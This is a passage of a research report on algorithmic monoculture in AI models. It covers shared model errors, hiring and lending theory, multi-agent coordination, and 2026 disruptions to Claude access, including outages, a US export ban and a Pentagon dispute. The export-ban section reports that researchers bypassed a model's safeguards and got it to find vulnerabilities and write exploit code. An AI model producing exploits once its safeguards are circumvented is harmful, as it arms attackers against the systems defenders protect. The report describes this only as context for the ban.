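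Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier. The leading models of late 2026 get far fewer such questions wrong, so these percentages may not apply to them.

### Shared blind spots, or just hard questions?

Much of this overlap can be explained by some questions being harder than others. Suppose a third of the questions are hard, and each of the two example models gets 60% of the hard ones wrong and none of the others. Each model is then wrong on 20% of all questions. Even if their errors on the hard questions are independent, both will be wrong on 36% of those questions, which is 12% of all questions. This is the same joint error rate that gave a ratio of 3 and a correlation of 0.5.

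Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, pressed this objection against both Kim's and Goel's results. (Nikhil Garg worked on Kim's study too.) They reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates the chance of a right answer as:

P(right) = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is higher for easier questions, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Jo and colleagues gave every answer option its own values, so the method also accounts for especially tempting wrong answers. Any correlation that remains after this adjustment may reflect monoculture.

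Not much remained. Correlations that had looked strongly positive shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative.

That result is evidence that earlier researchers had mostly measured the difficulty of exam questions, but it isn't conclusive. Jo and colleagues also showed that correcting for difficulty can hide the shared mistakes it is meant to isolate. Nobody knows a question's difficulty in advance, so researchers estimate it from how many models get the question wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard.

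Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by analysing OpenAI's models on their own. The correlations became indistinguishable from noise, even though models from one company probably have a lot in common. When they added other companies' models, the similarity among OpenAI's reappeared, because the added models correctly answered some of the questions that had seemed hard. The same thing happened with 57 simple programs that predicted people's incomes from census data. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so no statistical test can determine how much monoculture there is until someone decides how much agreement counts as normal.

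For the Hugging Face models, they concluded that some monoculture exists. The models fell into two clusters, which matched who had built them and what they were built from, rather than which subjects they were good at. They could not tell whether monoculture exists among the HELM models, which may be too similar for their shared traits to be detectable.

This makes the effect sizes in the earlier work unreliable, or at least means that nobody should quote "60% against 33%" as the amount of monoculture. The finding that better models err more alike is also open to question, because improving models tend to fix their easy errors first, and the hard questions that remain are ones that other good models also get wrong. Goel and colleagues had checked for this and found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, but they did not use Jo's correction.

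The comparisons between pairs of models are stronger evidence. Every pair on a leaderboard answers the same questions, so question difficulty cannot easily explain why two models from the same developer agree more than two equally accurate models from different developers. Difficulty also cannot plausibly explain the 99.87% figure.

Toups and colleagues had considered an early version of the objection and found it partly right. In their data on facial expressions, joint failures were more common for pictures that human labellers disagreed about, but they also occurred where nearly all the labellers agreed. Difficulty alone could explain their results only if about a quarter of all cases were roughly three and a half times as hard as average. The skin pictures gave the objection more support, because when both dermatologists were right, the two models failed together no more often than chance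 would predict.

The cause of a shared mistake may not matter much to people who rely on the models. If every model misreads a patient's lesion, the patient is just as badly off whether the image was difficult or the models learned from the same material. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. If a question is hard for any model, buying a different one won't help, but asking a person with more information might. If it is hard only for models trained on the same material, a model trained on different material could get it right.

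### Do forecasters pick up the models' errors?

Exam questions are very different from the decisions that organisations use models for. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested forecasts instead, using data from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events. Three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each estimated probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known.

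The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.78 after Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers were probably in the models' training data.

That figure should also be compared with a baseline above zero. A forecaster's error here is the probability given minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so all three models' errors include the same outcome. Two people who know nothing and always answer "about 50%" would have almost perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would depend almost entirely on the outcome. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, which is a fairer baseline if that research used comparable questions.

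Taken at face value, a correlation of 0.77 leaves little reason to consult all three models. The usual formula for how many independent forecasters n equally good ones are worth is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the correlation. It gives about 1.2 for the three models, close to the paper's figure of 1.3. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average.

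Spiro then looked for signs that people had absorbed these errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they were also moving towards the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro detected no influence from the models.

This is weak evidence that the models' errors don't spread to people. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Its second measurement came from early 2023, only a few months after the launch, and it compared people's forecasts with those of models released too late for them to have consulted. Metaculus users are also unusually good at forecasting. Their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models, so these users had little reason to defer to the models. An office worker with a deadline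 and no forecasting record might defer more.

Another result suggests that people may have influenced the models. Before ChatGPT launched, the crowd tended to be too confident about the same subjects as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five categories. Spiro infers that the models learned these biases from human writing. Five categories are very few, and the resemblance disappeared after the launch, which could be chance. But if the inference is right, a person who asks a model for a second opinion may get a common human mistake.

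### Where the similarity comes from

Leading developers all train on large parts of the public internet. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues tested the effect of sharing training data. They trained simple programs to make different predictions about the same people, such as whether somebody had a job and whether they had health insurance. The programs either all learned from the same records or each learned from separate records from the same source. Programs that shared records were generally wrong about the same people more often, even though individual error rates were almost identical in the two setups.

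Building on the same foundation model had less predictable effects. For photographs of celebrities, programs adapted from a shared model failed together less often than programs trained from scratch on the photographs. The shared model's earlier training on a much wider range of pictures may have kept the adapted programs from picking up the quirks of a single collection. Programs made by adding a thin final layer to the unchanged shared model failed together more often than those made by retraining the whole model.

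Developers also routinely train open models on the outputs of a few leading models. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on the same model's outputs share more security weaknesses.

### Can developers make errors differ?

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether it is mathematically possible to use one set of data to produce several classifiers that are each accurate and rarely all fail the same person. A classifier here is a program that answers yes or no, for instance to a loan application.

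Whether different models make the same mistakes depends on why they fail. Suppose one qualified applicant in a thousand belongs to an unusual group, and the data contain 1,000 past applicants. There is a 37% chance that none of them comes from that group. In that case, every classifier trained on the data may reject the group's members, and training ten more on the same records adds no information about them. With 5,000 records, the chance of missing the group falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst cases, reducing the chance of joint failure to γ requires an amount of data that grows at least in proportion to log(1/γ).

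Other errors come from chance events during training, such as the random settings from which a program starts. Retraining on the same data can then help a great deal. If a single run fails a given person with probability q, below one half, k runs all fail that person with a probability of at most:

(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

Here ρ is the upper limit on how often a run's prediction for that person would change if the training data were different but the random settings were the same. When q is 10% and ρ is 1%, for at least 90% of the datasets the developer might have drawn, three runs all fail the person at most 2.7% of the time.

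Cohen and colleagues also cite an earlier result that, under certain assumptions, two classifiers each trained on a different half of the records have a better guarantee against joint failure than one classifier trained on all of them and used for both purposes. The proofs cover yes-or-no classifiers, so they don't show how well the same methods would work for language models. Still, they suggest that a bank that wants real protection from a second model should care more about the model's training data than its vendor. The market may not supply such a model, because a classifier trained on half the data will usually be less accurate on its own, and customers tend to compare models one at a time.

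## Is it worse for everyone to use one model than for each to use a different one?

If different models already share many of their mistakes, society might lose little by replacing them all with one good model. Most of the theory on this question concerns hiring, where several employers judge the same people and each person can take only one job. In this research, polyculture can also mean that employers rely on their own recruiters instead of an algorithm.

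### Why a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rely on its own recruiter or buy a ranking from a vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but if both firms buy it, they get the same list with the same mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate.

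Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. One formula that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the Mallows model, makes a ranking less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order:

P(ranking) ∝ φ^(−pairs in the wrong order)

A higher φ means a more accurate ranking. If φ is 2 for the recruiters and 2.15 for the vendor, a recruiter puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time and the vendor does so 59.5% of the time. The average value of the person a firm hires is then:

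| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the shared ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 1.241 | 1.230 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 1.272 | 1.233 |

A firm gets a better hire from the shared ranking whatever its rival does, so both buy it. Each then averages 1.233, less than the 1.241 they would get if both kept their recruiters. The second firm to switch gains only 0.003 and lowers its rival's average by 0.039.

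The loss falls on whichever firm hires second. The firm that hires first does better with the shared ranking (1.466 against 1.429), but the second firm has to take the next candidate on the same list and gets 1.000 instead of 1.054. Its own recruiter would have reassessed anyone the first firm had underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two jobs to fill, which can either hire its top two candidates today or hire one and meet again tomorrow to rank the rest from scratch. Under the conditions of their theorem, meeting again is better on average.

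They proved that, under those conditions, some shared ranking of this harmful kind exists however good the recruiters are. In this example, a shared ranking is of that kind only if φ is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Below that range, a firm whose rival has bought the ranking does better with its own recruiter, and above it, the extra accuracy makes up for the lost variety.

The losses are also small. In this example, the loss is 0.7%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example with a loss of about 4% and another, with three firms, in which average value falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under a different standard model of ranking errors, sharing does no harm. They can construct cases with much larger losses if a bad hire costs a firm more than the person produces.

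*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; this is Robert Kleinberg, whereas Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper) proves a limit to the damage. When firms choose freely among any number of shared and private rankings, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of what the best possible set of choices would give. The proof assumes that no candidate has negative value and that every ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Losing half would be terrible, but that is a worst case, and the losses in the worked examples are far smaller.

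### Rejected by every employer

The average loss could be small even if a few people have a very large loss. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2022 that, at the extreme, each applicant gets an interview everywhere or nowhere.

Kathleen Creel makes a moral argument against monoculture in an unpublished manuscript. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) summarize it in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, then disagree with it. Creel starts from contractualism, the view that an arrangement is wrong if somebody affected by it could reasonably reject it. Creel argues that people whom the software screens out of every job could reasonably reject monoculture if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce this kind of exclusion rather than shift it onto others.

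Creel would prefer each firm to add some randomness to its screening instead. The argument for this is strongest when scores near the cutoff are barely better than guesses, because firms then lose very little by randomizing. It also doesn't depend on discrimination. Someone whom every employer rejects because of a quirk in the software has the same complaint whether or not the quirk affects a particular race or gender.

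*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens, using records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position then either recommended them or did not. Employers typically rejected anyone without a recommendation.

Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any. Among those who applied for ten, 4% were not recommended for any. As a rough guide, if decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, these figures would be about 3% and 0.02%.

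Some of that excess may be justified, because a weak applicant can be rejected everywhere even if every employer judges separately. Bommasani and colleagues compared their data with an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, rejections by every company were no more common than chance would predict. But the researchers had made the fictitious applicants about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on whom to reject.

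The vendor also ran a sample of 939 real applicants through 495 of its models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But applicants would have needed to apply for about 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

### The reply: the number of jobs stays the same

Hedden and Raghavan think Creel's argument puts too much weight on screening. An applicant who passes the software screen but fails the interview still has no job, so they ask who ends up employed.

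If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people end up without a job whether the firms all use one model or each use a different one. Even when firms share a ranking, another firm may still hire a candidate whom the first rejected, because the top candidate can take only one job and the next firm then hires the runner-up.

Their example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each. Suppose nobody knows anything about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely. If both firms use the same algorithm, there are six possible rankings, and C comes last in two of them, so C has a one in three chance of not being hired.

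With two separate algorithms there are 36 pairs of rankings. C misses out in two situations:

- Firm 1 hires A, and Firm 2 ranks B above C. This happens in 2 × 3 = 6 pairs.
- Firm 1 hires B, and Firm 2 ranks A above C. This happens in another 6 pairs.

That makes 12 out of 36, which is also one in three.

Polyculture can exclude a person even if no algorithm ranks them last. Suppose two firms each hire one person. If Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, then B gets no job despite coming second on both lists.

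The odds are equal only if we know nothing about the algorithms. If we knew that every available algorithm ranked some group last, a shared one would certainly exclude a group, while a mixture might not. If we knew that none did, a shared algorithm could not exclude a whole group, but an unlucky combination of different ones could.

Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether monoculture leaves the same people unemployed year after year. They argue that any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent work. This argument doesn't fit the pymetrics system well, which reused an applicant's game results for 330 days. Someone who did badly in January could take a course in March and still have the same results in November.

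### When the number of places isn't fixed

The reply is much weaker when one person's rejection doesn't create an opening for somebody else. Suppose three lenders each refuse 10% of the people who would repay a loan. If their errors are independent, all three refuse only 0.1% of these people, compared with 10% if they all use the same algorithm. The lenders could lower their cutoffs to lend the same total, but they could also invest the money elsewhere.

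Some of the extra lending under polyculture goes to people who would default. If each lender approves 10% of these people, 27% of them will find at least one willing lender under polyculture, compared with 10% under monoculture.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that a fixed score threshold changes the result, because more applicants then succeed under polyculture. But they treat lending as roughly similar to hiring because creditors have a certain amount to lend. That may be true of a small credit union with more applicants than money, but it is less convincing for a large bank that can raise more funds whenever it finds borrowers it likes.

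Welfare benefits are a clearer exception. If the law entitles everyone with a certain disability to a payment, wrongly refusing one person doesn't give the payment to another. Applicants usually have only one agency to apply to, so the practical equivalent of using different models is an appeal to someone who doesn't rely on the agency's model.

Most everyday uses of AI models also don't involve filling a fixed number of places. When a model misreads one patient's notes, no other patient gets a better diagnosis. For these uses, the fixed-jobs argument is no reason to worry less about shared errors.

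### Better hires or better jobs?

Even with a fixed number of jobs, the choice of system affects who gets them. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, model many firms and many applicants, with fewer jobs than applicants. Each firm sees an applicant's true value plus some error. Under monoculture all firms see the same error X, and under polyculture each firm has its own. An applicant of value v gets a job if:

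- under monoculture, v + X is above the firms' cutoff;
- under polyculture, v + the largest of the firms' errors is above a higher cutoff.

When many firms each use a different model (polyculture), almost every applicant is overrated by at least one firm. If very large errors are rare enough, each applicant's largest overestimate is about the same size, so who gets hired depends on applicants' true value. As the number of firms grows, they end up hiring only the best applicants, even though no individual firm judges well. If very large errors are common, hiring instead becomes close to random.

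Applicants as a group may still prefer monoculture. Anyone above the cutoff at one firm is above it at all of them and can take the job they most want. Under polyculture, people often get an offer only from a firm they like less. Strong applicants face a trade-off, because under monoculture a single bad evaluation can leave them with no offers.

Peng and Garg tested this with census data by simulating five firms, each with 1,000 openings, that used simple models to pick people with high incomes from 13,593 Texans. In 47 of 50 comparisons, the firms chose more accurately when each used a different model than when all five used any one of those models. In California, this happened in only 19 of 50. In all 50 Texas comparisons, people got jobs they ranked higher when the firms shared one model.

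### Effort and gaming

Another worry about monoculture is that a rejected applicant can't improve and try again if every firm uses the same score. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a sensible algorithm would take into account education and other things people can change. They also cite Peng and Garg's finding that sending more applications helps under polyculture but not under monoculture, so polyculture favours people with time and money. In US college admissions, students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

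The opposite worry is that a single algorithm gives everyone the same test to game. A variety of tests could encourage applicants to get better at the job, which should raise every score, rather than learn the tricks of one test, which raises only that score. But an applicant might instead pick one firm and game its test thoroughly. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that these considerations don't favour either arrangement in general, which seems right in the absence of evidence on how applicants behave.

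### Combining many algorithms into one

Hedden and Raghavan find the "wisdom of crowds" a better argument for polyculture, because several independent judgements contain more information than one. But all of those judgements can also be used in a monoculture if everyone relies on the same ensemble. An ensemble is a single algorithm that combines the outputs of many, for instance by averaging their scores.

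An ensemble can always match polyculture, because it could simulate every firm's choice and reproduce the result. It can often do better, because it uses every firm's information in every decision, whereas under polyculture each firm's information affects only its own decisions. As with the three forecasting models, an ensemble gains less if the errors are correlated. Averaging 25 algorithms, each with a typical error of 0.5, cuts the error to 0.1 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.36 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The overlap that researchers have measured between language models therefore weakens the case for both ensembles and polyculture.

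Hedden and Raghavan simulated the hiring of 1,000 candidates with independent errors of typical size 0.5. The ensemble hired the best people, polyculture was a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm did somewhat worse.

A central ensemble is hard to build. If one firm gives applicants a personality test and another studies their social media, the ensemble would need both kinds of data, even if the second adds little to the first. If the variety comes from hundreds of hiring managers, someone would have to ask all of them about every candidate, which removes much of the reason for using an algorithm. Competing firms also have little incentive to share information that helps them spot good candidates before their rivals do.

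### Giving unfamiliar candidates a chance

Perhaps the most compelling objection, according to Hedden and Raghavan, concerns learning. An algorithm that always picks the candidate who looks best collects no evidence on whether it was wrong about the others.

Suppose people from an unfamiliar training course succeed 60% of the time, but employers give up on the course after two failures in a row. If every employer follows one shared record, there is a 0.4², or 16%, chance that the first two recruits fail and all the employers abandon a good course. If three groups of employers keep separate records, the chance that all three abandon it after their first two recruits is 0.16³, or 0.4%.

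Hedden and Raghavan proved a version of this for repeated choices between two options. Over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely than one group that shares information to produce the evidence that identifies the better option. The problem is smaller in hiring, because firms can't all employ the same favourite candidate and have to try others. Even so, polyculture did better than ordinary monoculture in their simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring.

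An ensemble reduced the losses from bad choices further and learned about as much as polyculture. A shared system can also deliberately try uncertain options, as search engines and streaming services do. Users may not like being experimented on, but Hedden and Raghavan note that large platforms do this without losing them.

### Fifty shippers and twenty carriers

A market can lead algorithms that initially make the same choice to make different ones, even when they wouldn't diverge on their own. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated 50 companies sending goods by road. For 30 days, a language model acting for each company ranked its top three of 20 carriers, using their prices, ratings and other details. Full carriers turned loads away, and carriers in heavy demand raised their prices.

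In the standard version, with every company using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, the three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices on day one. By the last five days their share had fallen to 42%, compared with 18% if the companies had chosen at random. Companies had to try other carriers when one was full, and slower price changes delayed the spread but didn't change its final extent. As companies spread out, the average price they paid rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit.

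Ezaki and colleagues then tried to prevent the crowding. Across a larger set of runs, the top three carriers had ended up with an average of 46% of first choices. Showing how much room each carrier had left cut that share to 29% and roughly doubled the companies' gains from trade. Splitting the companies among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cut it only to 41%, a drop that could have been due to chance. Models from all three providers favoured the same carrier on day one.

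The choice of model still matters. When every company used Anthropic's model, demand was well spread out, while Google's model produced the most concentration. When all 50 companies followed one fixed scoring formula, only 23% of loads got a carrier, compared with about 90% when they used language models.

The companies also had nearly identical instructions, so the day-one consensus is probably an upper bound for real companies, which would write their own instructions and have their own contracts. But some services, such as advice on a medical symptom, have no capacity limit and no price that responds to demand, so nothing comparable would break up a consensus.

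Identical agents can also waste capacity they know about. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between one resource that could complete six jobs and another that could complete two. They completed six jobs if all nine picked the larger resource, but would have completed 7.3 on average if each had independently picked it with a probability of 81%.

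### One agent for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) found an advantage in centralisation. It tested AI agents in 77 situations where several people wanted a share of something limited, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. Either a single agent served everybody, or each person had a separate agent and the agents could message each other.

| Task and model | One agent for everyone | Separate agents |
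| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing a computing budget, Claude Opus 5 | 64% of the best possible result | 30% |
| Sharing a computing budget, Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% of the best possible result | 12% |
| Clinic appointments, GPT-5.6-sol, details spread over several calls | 93% of urgent cases handled | 57% |

In the largest groups, many separate agents never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything to manage the computing budget fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. In another task, agents often placed a group order before reading a message about what someone wanted.

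This comparison is between one decision-maker and many. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, so it is not evidence that one model is better than several. It does support pooling information, which is also why ensembles do well, but better rules could achieve much of the same benefit. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents not to put off urgent patients and to act on whatever they heard, the separate Opus 5 agents handled 95% of cases, against 84% for the single agent without those instructions.

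### What the hiring models leave out

None of the hiring models includes an outage at a shared vendor, which would leave every firm unable to rank applicants. An ensemble would be especially exposed, because 25 algorithms combined in one service could all fail together. Under polyculture, an outage at one vendor would delay only that vendor's customers.

The models also assume that accuracy stays the same. Kleinberg and Raghavan deliberately left out sudden shocks to show that monoculture can do harm without them, so the harm from a shared fault adds to the losses they calculated. Recruiters also have lapses, but rarely all at the same time. In the example with three candidates, suppose a faulty update makes the shared ranking random. Both firms then hire someone worth 1 on average, instead of 1.233. If this happened in one round out of every 28, it would double the loss from sharing.

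Finally, nobody in these models profits from owning the ranking. A real vendor could raise its price, favour some candidates or stop serving a customer. Robert Kleinberg's limit on the damage assumes that firms can choose freely between shared and private rankings. Firms that have dismissed their recruiters may no longer have that choice, which would let the vendor charge them more.

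## What has cut off access to widely used models?

In 2026, a technical fault, a US government order, and a very large customer's dispute with Anthropic each cut off users' access to the company's Claude models. The right preparation depends on the cause. A firm can wait out a three-hour fault but not a permanent ban. A second American provider can help in either case, unless a government order covers every American model.

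### The outages of 3 September 2026

On 3 September, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all began to fail within an hour and a half of each other, though some requests to each still went through. The times below are in UTC.

| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Cause the provider gave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:00 | An outage at SpaceXAI's computing centre in Memphis |
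| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 14:43 | Fix at 15:17, declared resolved at 16:55 | A routing error |

The starting times for Claude and Grok come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, and most of the other details come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes, or for 93 minutes if ChatGPT's problems continued after the fix. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google's public service history lists no incident that day.

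Claude and Grok probably failed for the same reason. Their problems began seven minutes apart, and SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic is one of SpaceXAI's compute partners. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in May to use the entire capacity of one SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reports that it shares a larger one there with SpaceXAI and Cursor. But Anthropic did not say whether its "infrastructure issue" was in Memphis, and SpaceXAI did not disclose what had gone wrong there.

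If Memphis was the cause, Claude and Grok shared a point of failure that day, and a firm that kept Grok as its fallback for Claude would have lost both.

ChatGPT's failure is harder to connect to the others. It began more than an hour later, and the cloud and network companies Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare showed no broad outage that would explain it. Info-Tech Research Group concluded that the evidence supported "overlapping outages, not one common outage", but said later incident reports might change this conclusion. People switching from Claude and Grok could have put extra load on ChatGPT, but OpenAI did not mention this.

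A rough calculation suggests that coincidence is a reasonable explanation. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the companies' own uptime figures over 90 days as 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website, which means about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. If those hours fell at random, the expected overlap would be:

0.0036 × 0.006 × 90 days ≈ 2.8 minutes

Chance alone would therefore produce an overlap of 34 to 93 minutes in about three to eight years, which makes it unusual but not extraordinary. Real outages probably coincide more often than chance predicts, because engineers tend to change software during working hours, when demand is highest.

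Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, points out that switching models helps little when several fail at once. The cause of the overlap matters to customers only afterwards. They can avoid depending on a shared computing centre by asking where each model runs, but their only protection against coincidental outages is a third option or a way of working without AI.

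### Are outages becoming more common?

The most quoted evidence comes from Ookla, which analysed 3.72 million problem reports that US users sent to the website Downdetector between January 2025 and mid-April 2026. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises the results. Ookla counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever reports about a service exceeded ten times its daily median. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot together had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

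Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, and much of that may reflect its growth. It received almost no reports until mid-July 2025, about 195 days into the 471-day period. If each of those early days had fewer reports than any later day, Claude's median for the whole period is the number it received on only the 41st quietest of the 276 later days. Ookla's threshold for Claude, ten times that median, was therefore ten times the reports of a quiet day, and an ordinary fault could pass it more easily as more people used Claude.

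The other three services had 12 disruption days in early 2026. The six disruption days a year earlier were probably all theirs, since so few people were reporting problems with Claude then. If so, their total doubled, while the headline figure rose 8.5-fold.

User reports don't measure uptime, as nocode.tech's *User-Reported AI Disruptions Surged 8.5× in a Year* notes. A ten-minute fault at midday can produce more reports than a three-hour fault at night. ChatGPT had only two disruption days in early 2026, but it had four of the five days with the most reports in the data, including one in December 2025 with roughly 68,000. Its median number of reports was lower in April 2026 than a year before, which Ookla takes as a sign of better reliability.

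Some of the disruption started in the cloud services that support the models. Ookla cites faults at Amazon Web Services on 20 October 2025 and at Microsoft Azure nine days later as examples of failures that AI users could notice.

### The US order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, the US government used its export-control powers to ban foreign nationals from using either model.

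The White House reportedly telephoned Anthropic at about 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave it roughly 90 minutes to disable the models, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026). The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

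The government was responding to a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. According to eWeek, the National Security Agency checked the report and concluded that users could remove the safeguards. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had played down the problem and refused to fix it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow, and the company later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

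Customers were vulnerable whichever side was right. The dispute centered on a security report they had not seen, and nothing in their own use of the model could have warned them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban. They argued that the ban had taken the best models away from people trying to find and repair flaws before attackers found them.

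Access came back in stages:

- **26 June:** The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
- **30 June:** It lifted the export controls on Fable 5.
- **1 July:** Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own website, API and coding tools.

Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait until Anthropic could reconnect those services too. Anthropic promised to keep this delay as short as possible (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Bove described the settlement as a "fragile truce" (*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The suspension lasted nearly 19 days, longer than the two weeks given in Bove's title.

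This gave researchers a natural experiment on how developers work without the model, but it was a mild test of dependence. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few firms can have rebuilt an important process around it, and any that had could go back to the model they had used the week before. An order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would do far more damage, especially if it also covered older versions.

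A second US provider would have been an adequate fallback in June, because the order named only two models, but such a fallback offers less protection to customers abroad. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) notes that before the order, US export controls had mainly restricted AI chips and hardware. Now that the government has applied them to a model, it could apply them to every leading American model at once. This possibility has strengthened calls in Europe for the region to have its own AI capacity. Instead of relying on a second US provider, a foreign firm could keep a downloaded copy of an open model, though its answers may be worse.

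The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, says AI developers and their customers need to consider whether to check users' nationality. Such checks might let American users keep access under a similar order, but a Canadian engineer on an American team would still lose it.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over the terms of a contract. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and military contractors had built it into their own products. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

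On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label the company a supply chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic refused. According to Pham's *The Government’s Block of Anthropic and the Future of AI Procurement*, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, although in practice agencies had six months to find replacements.

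The Pentagon then set its own deadline of 2 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the official in charge of the move, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. *미 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) cites a BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October, and attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained it.

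Replacing one model therefore took about seven months, with a direct order from the top and several rival providers eager for the work. This is one of the few real measurements of how easily a large organisation can replace a model. It may overstate the difficulty for an ordinary firm, since software for classified networks needs special security approval. It may also understate the difficulty of an abrupt cut-off, because Claude kept running throughout the move. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using it, a contradiction that Anthropic raised in court. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the changeover. A less cooperative supplier might have refused to help, and a bankrupt one might have been unable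 to.

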